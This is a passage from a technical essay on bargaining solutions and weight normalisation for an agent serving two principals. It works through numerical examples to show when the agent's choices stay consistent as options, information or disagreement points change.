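This result does not apply to the bargaining solutions, because they use a disagreement point and do not rank options as expected utility theory requires. Suppose Ann's utility x and Ben's utility y can be any nonnegative numbers with x + y at most 1, and both get 0 without an agreement. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both pick (1/2, 1/2), which might be a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1). They therefore rank the toss above each of its two possible results, which no expected-utility ranking can do.

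If outcomes that give Ben more than 1/2 become unavailable, the agreed point (1/2, 1/2) is still feasible and still maximizes the product xy, so the Nash solution does not change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does change, because the most Ben can get falls to 1/2 while the most Ann can get stays at 1. The line from the disagreement point now runs towards (1, 1/2) and leaves the feasible set at (2/3, 1/3). Removing outcomes that would not have been chosen therefore reduces Ben's share by a third.

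The weights need not change when this happens, because both points lie on the same straight edge of the frontier and tie under equal weights. Someone monitoring only the weights would not notice that the agent had abandoned its plan.

Nash (1950) defended contraction independence in *The Bargaining Problem* with an argument that suits plans rather well. If two rational people would agree on a certain bargain from a large set, they should also be willing to make a less restrictive agreement that only rules out bargains outside some smaller set containing that bargain. This agreement makes the smaller set their feasible set, so the solution should be the same for both sets. The agent does something very similar when it passes up the camping trip, because it rules out d and keeps a.

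This stability has a drawback. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, points out that no Pareto-optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant solution can satisfy both contraction independence and Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity condition. For an example of what goes wrong without monotonicity, keep the disagreement point at (0, 0) and suppose the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then drops to (1, 0). The Nash solution is (1, 0.7). Now suppose options disappear until the frontier runs from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). For any given payoff to Ann, the most Ben can get is no higher than before and usually lower, yet his payoff under the Nash solution rises from 0.7 to 0.75. No plan has been broken, because (1, 0.7) is no longer available, but Ben has benefited from losing opportunities that were good for him.

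### When the lost option was the fallback

Contraction independence applies only while the disagreement point stays the same, so it gives no protection if the option that disappears is the fallback.

Suppose, for example, that d is a service contract that continues until Ann and Ben agree on a replacement. The disagreement point is then (4, 0), so Ben needs a deal more than Ann does. Option a gives each of them a gain of 6 and is the Nash solution. If the contract expires before they settle, they will have no service, which is worth 2 to Ann and 6 to Ben. Option a would then give Ben no gain, and the Nash solution would move to the lottery between a and b that is worth (6, 8.4). Ann would lose 4 units and Ben would gain 2.4, even though a is still available.

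*No independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that Nash's stability is impossible without a specified fallback, the disagreement point, though it calls that point ugly. A short argument confirms the impossibility for any rule that returns a single Pareto-optimal outcome, treats the principals symmetrically and ignores the units and zero points of their utilities.

Suppose the options are all the ways of dividing one unit with nothing wasted. By symmetry, the rule picks (1/2, 1/2). If we remove the divisions that give Ann less than 1/4, the rest run from (1/4, 3/4) to (1, 0), and contraction consistency requires the rule to stay at (1/2, 1/2). But multiplying both utilities by 3/4 and then adding 1/4 to Ann's turns the original line into this shorter one, so a rule that disregards units and zero points must pick the shorter line's midpoint, (5/8, 3/8). The rule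 cannot do both. A disagreement point that stays where it was removes the contradiction, because the change of scale would have moved it, so the two problems are no longer the same up to scale.

### Normalising over undominated options only

An obvious repair to range normalisation is to compute the ranges over Pareto-optimal options only, which excludes dominated options like d. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, derive a rule of this kind from six axioms. They rescale each person's utility by its range over the Pareto-optimal outcomes, average across people, and measure how far an option falls short of the highest average. They intend the rule to measure inefficiency, not to guide sequences of choices, but an agent could use the same scale to choose. They also report that Arrow, in 1951, called ordinary 0–1 scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated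 options affect it.

The Pareto-optimal options on Ann and Ben's menu are a, b and c. Ann's range over these is 10 and Ben's is 4, whether or not d is available, so the agent plans to take b and does so.

Losing c still changes the weights, because it shrinks Ann's range from 10 to 5 and Ben's from 4 to 3. The ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's rises from 0.4 to exactly 0.6, which turns a clear preference for b over a into a tie. Adding a fifth option, e = (12, 4), produces a full reversal. With c available, Ann's range is 12 and Ben's is 6, and b scores highest at 1.25, against 1.17 for a and 1 each for c and e. Without c, the ranges are 7 and 5, and a scores highest at 1.11, against 1 each for b and e. If c is available only today, the agent will pass it up intending to take b, and then take a instead.

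Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms allow this. Their independence axiom requires the difference in inefficiency between two options to stay the same when other options are removed, but only if the values of each person's best outcome and worst Pareto-optimal outcome don't change. Losing c lowers the value of Ben's best outcome and raises that of Ann's worst Pareto-optimal one, so the axiom does not apply. They add in a footnote that if the axiom refers to each person's worst outcome, Pareto-optimal or not, the same approach leads to the ranking of ordinary range normalisation. The two rules therefore differ only in where they set the bottom of each person's scale, and an agent using either rule can lose an option that sets the top or bottom.

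### When no reversal can occur

Each of these rules measures utilities from certain reference points. If those points stay fixed, the agent keeps its earlier choice as long as it is available. For the Nash solution, fixing the disagreement point is enough. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also requires the two aspirations to stay fixed, according to results that Roth published in 1977 and Gonczarowski and Segev cite.

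A simple test for range normalisation comes from Peitler and Schlag's work. An option can disappear without affecting the ranking of the others if, for each principal, some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good, though the lottery can differ between principals. When all four options are available, option b passes. For Ann it is as good as an even gamble between a and c, and for Ben it is as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of c and a 1/4 chance of a. Option d fails because it is worth 0 to Ben and every other option is worth at least 6 to him. If there were a second option worth 0 to him, the agent could lose either of the two without affecting the ranking of the others, but not both.

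The agent's choice can also stay the same when the reference points move. If Ann's and Ben's ranges shrink in the same proportion, the ratio of their weights is unchanged. If the ratio changes, the change may be too small to alter the choice. Among a, b and c, option b has the highest total for any ratio between 1/5 and 3/5, so an agent that starts at 0.4 still chooses b after a small change in either direction. This is because b is a corner of the feasible set. On a smoothly curved frontier, like the one in the tariff negotiation, each ratio has its own best point, so even a tiny change in the ratio shifts the choice slightly.

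An option that is best for every principal stays best under any positive weights. Otherwise, an agent that maximises a weighted sum can guarantee consistent choices only by keeping the ratios between the weights fixed as its options change.

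## When information or new options arrive

An agent can also lose options by learning something. Suppose it will work for Ann or Ben tomorrow and doesn't yet know whether it will rain. Today it chooses among plans, such as working for Ann if it rains and for Ben if it stays dry. Once it sees rain, it only has to decide whom to work for on a wet day, so it can no longer balance helping Ann in the rain against helping Ben in dry weather. If it computes its weights from its available options, the weights may therefore change when it learns the weather.

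Economists call judgements "ex ante" if they are made before an uncertainty resolves and "ex post" if they are made after. Mongin and Pivato apply this distinction to the Pareto principle, which requires society to respect people's unanimous preferences, either ex ante or ex post. An agent that recomputes its weights can satisfy the ex post version every time and still violate the ex ante version.

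### A coin toss between two states

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two states the agent will face. In each state it has one unit of effort to divide between Ann and Ben. In state 1 the whole unit is worth 3 to Ann or 1 to Ben, and in state 2 it is worth 1 to Ann or 3 to Ben. Value is proportional to effort, and both principals get 0 if they reach no agreement.

Before the toss, the sensible plan is to spend all the effort on Ann in state 1 and all on Ben in state 2. Each then has a 50% chance of a utility of 3, for an expected utility of 1.5. Always working for Ann would give (2, 0) and always working for Ben would give (0, 2), so the frontier runs from (0, 2) through a corner at (1.5, 1.5) to (2, 0). Every rule in the table picks that corner if the agent applies it before the toss. The other columns show the results if the agent reapplies the rule after the toss.

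| Rule | Applied before the toss | Applied in state 1 | Applied in state 2 | Expected result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Range normalisation | (1.5, 1.5) | Every division ties | Every division ties | Depends on the tie-break |
| Equal gains | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |

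In state 1 the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 0). If Ann gets a share *x* of the effort, the product of the gains is 3*x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is one half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also splits the effort equally, because each principal gets half of the most they could gain. Equalising the gains is even worse, because it gives three quarters of the effort to whichever principal benefits less from it.

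If the agent bargains again after the toss, Ann and Ben each expect to get a third less than the plan would have given them, with either bargaining solution. This is a Pareto loss ex ante, so both would object in advance to bargaining again. By contrast, Ben came out ahead when the agent passed up the camping trip and then booked b instead of a.

Ann and Ben would not both object to a fresh bargain after the toss. In state 1 Ben gets nothing from the plan and 0.5 from a fresh bargain, so he would want one, and in state 2 Ann would. But if the agent faces a hundred independent tosses and renegotiates after each, both will almost certainly end up worse off than under the plan. If *H* tosses land on state 1, the plan gives Ann 3*H* and fresh bargains give her 50 + *H*. Both principals do better under the plan if *H* is from 26 to 74, and the chance of a result outside that range is less than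 one in a million. An agent that renegotiates whenever its situation changes may cause its principals such losses many times.

Range normalisation seems to do less badly here only because the numbers happen to produce a tie. In state 1 the rule divides Ann's utilities by 3 and Ben's by 1, so a unit of effort is then worth the same to both. The agent could break the tie by following its original plan. It could also pick the midpoint, which Kıbrıs mentions as a way to get a single answer when several options share the highest total, but then it would do no better than the bargaining solutions. If the benefits of effort diminish even slightly, the tie disappears. Suppose a share *x* of the effort is worth √*x* times the value of the whole unit. Before the toss, the agent plans to give nine tenths of the effort to whoever benefits more, which is worth 1.58 to each principal in expectation. After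 the toss, range normalisation and the two bargaining solutions all divide the effort equally, which lowers each principal's expected benefit to 1.41.

The same problem can arise when the coin affects only the disagreement point. Suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 10) to (8, 8) to (10, 0), and the disagreement point is either (8, 0) or (0, 8) with equal probability. The expected disagreement point is (4, 4), so bargaining before the toss gives the Nash solution (8, 8). Bargaining afterwards gives (9, 4) if the disagreement point is (8, 0) and (4, 9) if it is (0, 8), so each principal's expected utility is only 6.5.

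An agent can also avoid tossing a coin by grouping its decisions differently. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats moral theories as the bargaining parties and gives the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She divides her confidence equally between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters more, and a theory closer to common sense, on which the killing matters more. If Jenny applies the Nash solution to each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin both times, and the expected value is 0 by each theory's standards. If she considers the decisions together, she lets the two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 by each theory's standards.

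Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash solution. Ideally Jenny would bargain over all her decisions at once, but that is impractical, so a usable method should give much the same answer when she takes them in smaller batches. They note that maximising a weighted sum passes this test when the issues are separable. But it passes only if the weights are the same for both decisions. If Jenny normalised the ranges afresh for each decision, both would be ties.

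### Myerson's timing effect

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), the economist Roger Myerson worked out which rules give the same result before and after the toss. He considers rules that pick one pair of utilities from each feasible set. The sets are convex, and they are also comprehensive, meaning that if a pair of utilities is feasible, so is any pair that is lower for both principals.

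Let *S* and *T* be the feasible sets in two equally likely states. A plan picks one point from each, and its expected utilities lie halfway between them. All these midpoints together form the feasible set before the toss, ½*S* + ½*T*. A rule *F* is linear if, for these and any other probabilities,

*F*(½*S* + ½*T*) = ½*F*(*S*) + ½*F*(*T*).

The left-hand side is what the principals expect if they settle before the toss, and the right-hand side is what they expect if they wait. Concavity is a weaker condition, requiring only that the left-hand side be at least as good for each principal as the right-hand side, so nobody expects to lose by settling early.

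Myerson's first theorem is that a linear rule that always picks Pareto-optimal points must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a sum of utilities with fixed weights. His second is that a rule that is concave, Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

A weighted sum is linear, so the expected weighted total of a plan is the average of its totals in the two states. The agent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its options in the other, so it gets the best plan by maximising the total in each state separately. It therefore chooses the same plan whether it decides before or after the coin toss, provided that it breaks any ties in the same way both times.

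The coin example shows why other rules fail. If the agent starts from an equal division in both states and shifts a tenth of a unit of effort to Ann in state 1, she gains 0.3 and Ben loses 0.1. Shifting a tenth of a unit to Ben in state 2 reverses these numbers, so both principals gain overall from the two shifts. Such a swap exists whenever a rule trades Ann's utility against Ben's at different rates in different states. The average of the rule's choices is then not Pareto optimal, yet linearity requires the rule to select that average before the toss. A rule that is both linear and Pareto optimal must therefore use the same exchange rate for every feasible set. After the toss, the Nash solution implies that Ann's weight is a third of Ben's in state 1 and three times his in state 2. Either ratio would have been compatible with the original plan if the agent had used it in both states.

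The rule that equalises gains is concave but not linear. Under it, neither principal can ever do worse by settling early, and in the coin example both do much better. The Nash solution is not concave, so settling early can leave one principal worse off. Suppose that in state 1 a unit of effort is worth 1 to whoever receives it, and that in state 2 the agent's only useful action is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If they bargain after the toss, they split the effort in state 1, and their expected utilities are (1.75, 0.75). If they bargain before it, Ben gets all the effort in state 1 because Ann expects more from state 2, and their expected utilities are (1.5, 1). Ann would therefore rather wait, while Ben would rather settle now.

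Myerson's utilitarian rule requires someone to fix the units of utility, because its weights do not adjust if Ben's numbers double. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) derives a rule that does adjust by keeping Nash's other three axioms and replacing contraction independence with a weak form of linearity. This rule, the relative utilitarian bargaining solution, maximises the sum of the principals' proportional gains. Unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, it is ex ante efficient when the bargaining problem is a lottery over future problems. Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* shows that, under certain conditions, it also gives each person the highest expected utility of any solution that does not depend on the units of utility.

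Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, explains the linearity axiom as a requirement of dynamic consistency. An arbitrator plans an outcome for each possible bargaining set before knowing which one will arise, and the plan's expected outcome must be the solution to the expected bargaining set.

None of this justifies normalising the ranges again after the toss, as the example with diminishing benefits shows. Before the toss, Ann's range over all the plans is the probability-weighted average of her ranges in the two states, and Ben's is the same average of his. The ratio of their weights is therefore certain to stay the same only if the ratio of their ranges is the same in every state. In the coin example, the ratio of their ranges is 1 before the toss and either 1/3 or 3 afterwards.

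### Fairness before and after the toss

Myerson's first theorem will not persuade someone who thinks a fair chance has value in itself. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, discuss an example by the economist Peter Diamond. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen outright, or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the government is indifferent between the two recipients and maximises a weighted sum, it is also indifferent about whether to toss the coin, but many people think the toss is better.

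Epstein and Segal build this view into their axioms. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, but some people prefer the first and others the second, society must strictly prefer an even gamble between them. They also assume the Pareto principle and a symmetry condition, and prove that society then maximises a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two principals with positive gains, the Nash product is such a function.

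An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how such a function can change an agent's preferences when information arrives. Two states are equally likely. Act one gives the parties (2, 1) in the first state and (1, 2) in the second, while act two gives them (2, 1) in both. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash product of the expected utilities is 2.25 for act one and 2 for act two, so the agent prefers act one. But it already knows that it will be indifferent once it learns the state, because the acts are identical in the first state and have equal Nash products in the second.

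Diamond's case is more awkward, because an agent that recomputes may never hand over the good. The Nash solution calls for a coin toss. Suppose Ann wins. The agent still has the good and the same options as before, including another toss, so the Nash solution is to toss again. To stop tossing, the agent has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance, which means judging the whole plan rather than only what remains of it.

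Peitler would rather give up the preference for tossing. If Ann and Ben care about the procedure, a public toss is a different outcome from giving Ann the good, and their utilities should reflect that. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. None of these reasons applies when an unbiased arbitrator tosses in secret, and Peitler doubts that anyone should still insist on a toss in that case. On this view, fairness means giving both parties equal consideration. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases.

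The secret toss is a good test, and it removes much of the appeal of Diamond's example. Someone who still prefers the toss can avoid the Pareto loss in the coin example only by applying their standard of fairness once, to complete plans.

### Preferences confined to one world

So far Ann and Ben have each had a stake in both states, so a gain in one could make up for a loss in the other. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, gives an example where this assumption is doubtful. A person has two aims, saving the world and playing video games, with bargaining powers of 2/3 and 1/3. They might be in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of work in world 5 does five times as much good as an hour in world 1. They decide how to divide their time in each world before finding out which one they're in.

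If gaming counts as a single party, the Nash solution maximises the product of the total good done raised to the power 2/3 and the total time spent gaming raised to the power 1/3. The person should then spend all their time gaming in worlds 1 and 2 and all their time working in the other three.

Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents the wish to play. Gaming in world 1 does nothing to satisfy the wish to play games in world 5, whereas saving the world may matter equally wherever it happens. Garrabrant therefore splits gaming into five parties, one for each world, each with a power of 1/15. The share of time spent working in world *i* is then (*i* − 1)/*i*. The table compares both bargains with what happens if the person bargains only after learning which world they are in.

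| Share of time spent on saving the world | One gaming party | Five gaming parties | Bargaining afresh in each world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| World 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| World 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| World 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| World 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Total good done | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Total time gaming | 2 | 2.28 | 1.67 |

Bargaining afresh gives both aims lower totals than the first plan does, the same Pareto loss as in the coin example. But Garrabrant argues that the first plan exploits the gaming preferences in worlds 3, 4 and 5, because they get nothing and the compensation goes to preferences in worlds that don't matter to them. With five gaming parties, even world 5 keeps a fifth of its time for games. Spending no time on work in world 1 exploits nobody, because the extra work elsewhere serves the aim of saving the world.

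Suppose we likewise treat Ann and Ben as four parties, an Ann and a Ben in each state, who don't care about the state they are not in. The Nash solution before the toss then divides the effort equally in both states, as bargaining afterwards does. Waiting no longer causes a Pareto loss, because a party that loses under the original plan in one state gets no compensation in the other.

The answer therefore depends on who the principals are. If Ann is one person who doesn't know how the coin will land, and her utility function correctly describes her preferences between gambles, then she prefers an even chance of 3 to equal chances of 1.5 and 0.5. Treating her as two principals overrides that preference. Garrabrant would reply that the wish to play games is different, because it is a preference, before the outcome is known, for fewer hours spread evenly across the possible worlds over more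 hours in a few of them. The objection is much stronger when the principals are different people. If an agent will serve one family in state 1 and another in state 2, it can hardly justify the first family's loss by pointing to the second family's gain.

### A dominated option turns up

Gaining an option can do as much harm as losing one. If the earlier example is reversed, Ann and Ben's agent starts with only a, b and c, and under range normalisation it chooses b. If it then discovers the dominated option d, it switches to a, because d widens Ben's range and so lowers his weight. Ben loses 3 units because the agent discovered an option that is very bad for him and that it would never have chosen.

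If an agent's choices satisfy property α, the contraction consistency condition, then when a new option arrives the agent either keeps its earlier choice or switches to the new option. Switching from b to a violates the condition because a was already available.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a case that a charity might face. Abdullah must choose among grant applications and is unsure whether animals have moral status. The first column of numbers gives each application's value if animals have moral status, and the second gives its value if only humans count.

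| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal confidence in the two views and only the first three applications, eradicating the disease scores highest under range normalisation, at 1.4 against 1 for each of the others. The fourth application, a proposal to torment rats, increases the range on the first view, that rats matter, from 10 to 70. This reduces that view's influence on the choice, because the normalised difference between cash transfers and eradication almost vanishes on it. Cash transfers now win by 1.86 to 1.83.

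Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it compelling that Abdullah should decide as if the fourth application had never come in. They call this condition independence of Pareto dominated alternatives. It is weaker than Nash's contraction independence, but the Nash solution can violate it if the disagreement point depends on the options. If Abdullah sets that point at the worst available value on each view, the fourth application moves it from (10, 0) to (−50, 0), and the Nash solution also switches from eradication to cash transfers. They suggest using only the Pareto-optimal options to set the disagreement point. This is the same repair already described for range normalisation, and it has the same limits.

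Many new options are harmless. Peitler and Schlag's test for lost options also applies to added ones. For example, when the menu is a, b and c, adding an option worth between 0 and 10 to Ann and between 6 and 10 to Ben does not change the ranking of a, b and c.

Another possible requirement is that new options never leave anyone worse off. Kıbrıs calls this strong monotonicity. The egalitarian solution satisfies it, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not. But the egalitarian solution also did worst when the agent waited for the coin toss, so a rule that prevents new options from harming anyone may not protect them from the effects of new information.

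### Options foreseen and options never conceived

If the agent knew that d might become available, it could have planned for it. Let *q* be the probability that d becomes available. The arrival of d is then like the coin toss, with a, b and c available in one state and all four options in the other. Ann's range is 10 in both states. Ben's is 4 without d and 10 with it, so his range over plans is 4 + 6*q*, and the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is 0.4 + 0.6*q*.

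Since a beats b when this ratio is above 0.6, the agent should plan to take a if *q* is more than one third and b if *q* is less, whether or not d becomes available. An agent that recomputes its weights takes a if d is available and b if it isn't, so it breaks its plan in one of the two cases unless *q* is exactly one third, where a and b tie.

With only these options, breaking the plan just shifts utility between Ann and Ben. Both can lose if there is also a compromise f = (8, 7.6), which lies between a and b and leaves both ranges unchanged. If *q* is one half, the ratio before the uncertainty resolves is 0.7. Since f is the best option for any ratio between about 0.47 and 0.8, the agent plans to take f whether or not d arrives. If it recomputes, the ratio is 0.4 without d, so it takes b, and 1 with d, so it takes a. Ann and Ben then expect 7.5 each, so the possibility of d, which nobody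 wants, leaves them both worse off than with f, which would have given them 8 and 7.6 for certain.

The original plan contains no instruction for an option that nobody had conceived of, so an agent that switches from b to a after discovering one is not dynamically inconsistent. The switch still violates property α, and Ben can still ask why he should lose 3 units because of an option that the agent will not take.

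Peitler and Schlag's other rule, which measures ranges over all the possible alternatives in a setting, helps only with options that were in that set from the beginning. It works well where the setting has natural limits. In their monopolist example, the possible alternatives are the results of all prices at or above cost, so an unexpected price within those limits cannot widen anyone's range. Most agents have no such limits. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the choice should not depend on whether the list of all possible options includes some dominated option, and a list that somebody has to draw up is bound to leave options out.

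The two kinds of option also overlap. An agent may be fairly sure that a new option will appear but have no idea what it will be. To compute a range, the agent would need to know how good or bad the option could be for each principal, not just how likely it is to appear. It can guess, but its weights then depend on the guess. Even an agent committed to its initial weights will need some way to value an option that was not on any principal's scale.

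## Bargaining again at every step

When an agent bargains repeatedly for its principals, each new round needs a disagreement point, which is what the principals get if the talks fail. It can be the last agreement, or whatever Ann and Ben could each get at that moment without an agreement. Either way, it usually changes between rounds, and the Nash solution's contraction independence protects a plan from revision only if the disagreement point stays the same.

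### Starting from the last agreement

Suppose the agent has one unit of effort, worth 1 to whichever of Ann and Ben receives it, and both get 0 without an agreement. Their utilities x and y add up to at most 1, and the Nash solution is (1/2, 1/2). Now the agent acquires a tool that makes its effort worth three times as much to Ann, so the limit becomes x/3 + y ≤ 1. If Ann and Ben had waited for the tool before bargaining, they would have split the effort equally and received (1.5, 0.5). If they instead bargain again with their earlier agreement as the fallback, they get (1, 2/3).

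The results differ because the tool reduces the effort needed to honour Ann's side of the first agreement but not Ben's. Giving Ann her 1/2 now takes a sixth of the effort, while giving Ben his 1/2 still takes half. The Nash solution splits the remaining third equally, which leaves Ann with a third of the effort and Ben with two thirds. Both results are Pareto optimal, so settling early has only moved utility from Ann to Ben.

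In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) proposed a condition that rules this out. When one feasible set contains another and both have the same disagreement point, bargaining over the larger set must give the same result as bargaining over the smaller one first and then using that agreement as the disagreement point for the larger. The Nash solution fails this condition, as the example shows. The rule that equalises gains satisfies it because it raises both utilities by equal amounts until it reaches the frontier. With the tool, it gives (0.75, 0.75) whether or not Ann and Ben first agreed on (1/2, 1/2).

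Kalai used the condition to characterise a family of rules called proportional solutions. Each starts at the disagreement point and moves in a fixed direction until it reaches the frontier. If Ann gains two units for every one that Ben gains, the agreement is (2/3, 1/3) without the tool and (1.2, 0.6) with it, again whether or not there is a stop.

Choosing the direction means choosing an exchange rate between the principals. As in the tariff talks, which agreement gives equal gains depends on the units. If someone doubles Ben's utilities, the equal-gains agreement with the tool becomes 1.2 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben on his old scale, the same as in the two-for-one direction. A scale-invariant rule picks the same outcome whatever the units. If it is also Pareto optimal and symmetric, and does not depend on outcomes below the disagreement point, it must pick the midpoint of every straight frontier.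 Such rules, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, therefore give the same answers as the Nash solution in the example and fail for the same reason.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, starts from a more practical question and reaches the same family. Suppose Ann and Ben do not yet know whether the agent will get the tool. They want to wait until they find out, but they worry that their talks might collapse in the meantime and leave them with nothing. They could protect themselves by signing an interim agreement that is better for both than (0, 0). Neither has a reason to resist it if the final bargain stays the same whether or not the agent gets the tool.

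Under the Nash solution no such agreement exists. The bargain without the tool stays at (1/2, 1/2) only if the interim agreement gives Ann and Ben equal amounts, and the bargain with the tool stays at (1.5, 0.5) only if the agreement gives Ann three times as much as Ben. Only (0, 0) meets both conditions. An interim agreement on (0.25, 0.25) would lower Ann's final utility with the tool from 1.5 to 1.25. Under equal gains, any interim agreement that gives both the same amount, below 1/2, leaves both bargains unchanged. Rachmilevitch proves that, given three mild conditions, the proportional solutions are the only ones that always allow such an agreement.

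An alternative is to sign two agreements at the start, one for each case. Rachmilevitch objects that such contracts can be complicated and costly, and that they offer no protection if the talks collapse before anyone knows which case applies. The first objection is weaker for an artificial agent, because a plan already specifies what to do in each case. The second matters only if the principals can still walk away while they wait.

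Suppose instead that the weights are fixed, with Ben's utility counting twice as much as Ann's. Without the tool, the agent works only for Ben, which gives (0, 1). With the tool, an hour for Ann is worth more even after weighting, so the agent works only for Ann, which gives (3, 0). If the agent ignores disagreement points, it arrives at (3, 0) whether or not it bargained earlier. But if the earlier agreement guarantees Ben his utility of 1, the agent stays at (0, 1). The guarantee causes this failure, since the weights have not changed.

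*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021) weakens Kalai's condition enough to admit a rule that maximises the sum of utilities among outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. One of the other axioms requires Pareto optimality only where everyone can have their best outcome at once. Replacing that axiom with a weaker efficiency condition that applies to every bargaining problem admits only one other solution, equal gains.

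### Smaller and smaller steps

If principals bargain often, each round changes little, and the choice of bargaining rule may matter less. O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, study the limiting case, where the feasible set grows over time according to an agenda, as when partners share profits that accumulate through the year. A function *f* gives the time at which each combination of utilities becomes feasible. A solution is a path φ(*t*) that gives the agreement at each time *t*.

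Their time-consistency axiom applies to restarts. If the parties stop at any agreement on the path and begin again from there with the same agenda, they must continue along the same path. Together with Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and a continuity condition, this axiom leaves exactly one solution. With *n* parties, the utility of party *i* grows at the rate

φ_i′(*t*) = 1 / (*n* · ∂*f*/∂x_i),

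with the derivative taken at the current agreement. The equation is easier to read if *t* is a growing budget. The derivative is then the current price of one more unit of party *i*'s utility, and each party gets an equal share of every new euro to spend at its own price.

Different rules lead to the same path because the frontier is almost straight over a very small step. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both pick the midpoint of a straight frontier, so they split the new money equally. O'Neill and colleagues prove that both solutions converge to the path above as the steps shrink, as does any other rule that picks this midpoint and varies smoothly enough.

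Suppose that giving Ann a utility of x uses x + x² of the budget and giving Ben a utility of y uses y, so each additional unit of Ann's utility uses more than the last. The budget grows from 0 to 2, and each agreement is the disagreement point for the next.

| Number of equal steps | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.549, 1.150) | (0.562, 1.123) |
| 2 | (0.579, 1.086) | (0.584, 1.074) |
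| 4 | (0.597, 1.046) | (0.599, 1.042) |
| Limit | (0.618, 1) | (0.618, 1) |

As the number of bargaining steps increases, each principal's share approaches half the money. With a single step, the Nash solution allocates only 0.85 to Ann because her returns diminish. More frequent bargaining therefore helps Ann and hurts Ben even though the budget and their preferences stay the same, so choosing how often the agent recomputes is also a choice about how to divide the money.

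The limit is also unusual in depending only on how each party ranks outcomes, not on the strength of its preferences or its attitude to risk. In the example, Ann gets half the money whatever increasing function describes her utility, so neither principal could gain by pretending to be less averse to risk, whereas the candidate country could in the tariff talks. O'Neill and colleagues point out that, as Shapley showed in 1969, no symmetric, Pareto-optimal rule for a single two-person bargain can have this property.

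The axiom O'Neill and colleagues use is much weaker than Kalai's, though. Kalai requires the same final agreement whichever smaller set the parties settle first, while they require consistency only along one given agenda. The speed of the agenda doesn't affect the final agreement, but the order of issues can. An agent can use this solution without fixing an exchange rate in advance, but someone has to fix the agenda.

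### When earlier steps use something up

Under Kalai's condition, an earlier agreement sets a minimum, but the agent can still rearrange everything above it. An agent that acts between rounds has less freedom, because it cannot take back the effort it has already spent.

Suppose the agent has one unit of effort on Monday, worth 3 to Ann or 1 to Ben, and another on Tuesday, worth 1 to Ann or 3 to Ben. This is the earlier coin-toss example with the two states occurring one after the other. If Ann and Ben bargain once over both days, the Nash solution and equal gains both give Monday to Ann and Tuesday to Ben, so each gets 3. If they apply equal gains to each day separately, each gets 0.75 per day, or 1.5 in total, which is half of what the plan would have given them, even though equal gains passes Kalai's test.

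With the Nash solution, the agent starts on the same plan and gives Ann all of Monday. On Tuesday it bargains again. Only Tuesday's effort is left and both would get 0 without an agreement, so it splits that effort equally. Ann's total is now 3.5 and Ben's is 1.5, half of what the agent promised him. The agent could have foreseen this on Monday.

Alain Haurie described this problem in 1976 in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution*. In a differential game, several players continuously influence a changing state, such as a stock of fish, and collect payoffs as it evolves. According to Petrosyan and Yeung, in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, Haurie showed that the Nash solution lacks dynamic consistency when applied directly to such a game. The reason can be seen in Petrosyan's *Time-consistency* (2015). As the players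 follow the agreed path, the outcomes they can still reach change, and so do the payoffs each could guarantee without the others. Solving the problem again with the new values generally leads to a different endpoint.

In the two-day example, the agent breaks its plan because it treats Tuesday as a new problem. It could instead count the 3 that Ann has already received toward her total and keep the original disagreement point for the two-day totals. The totals still achievable on Tuesday are a subset of the original ones and include (3, 3), so contraction independence preserves the plan.

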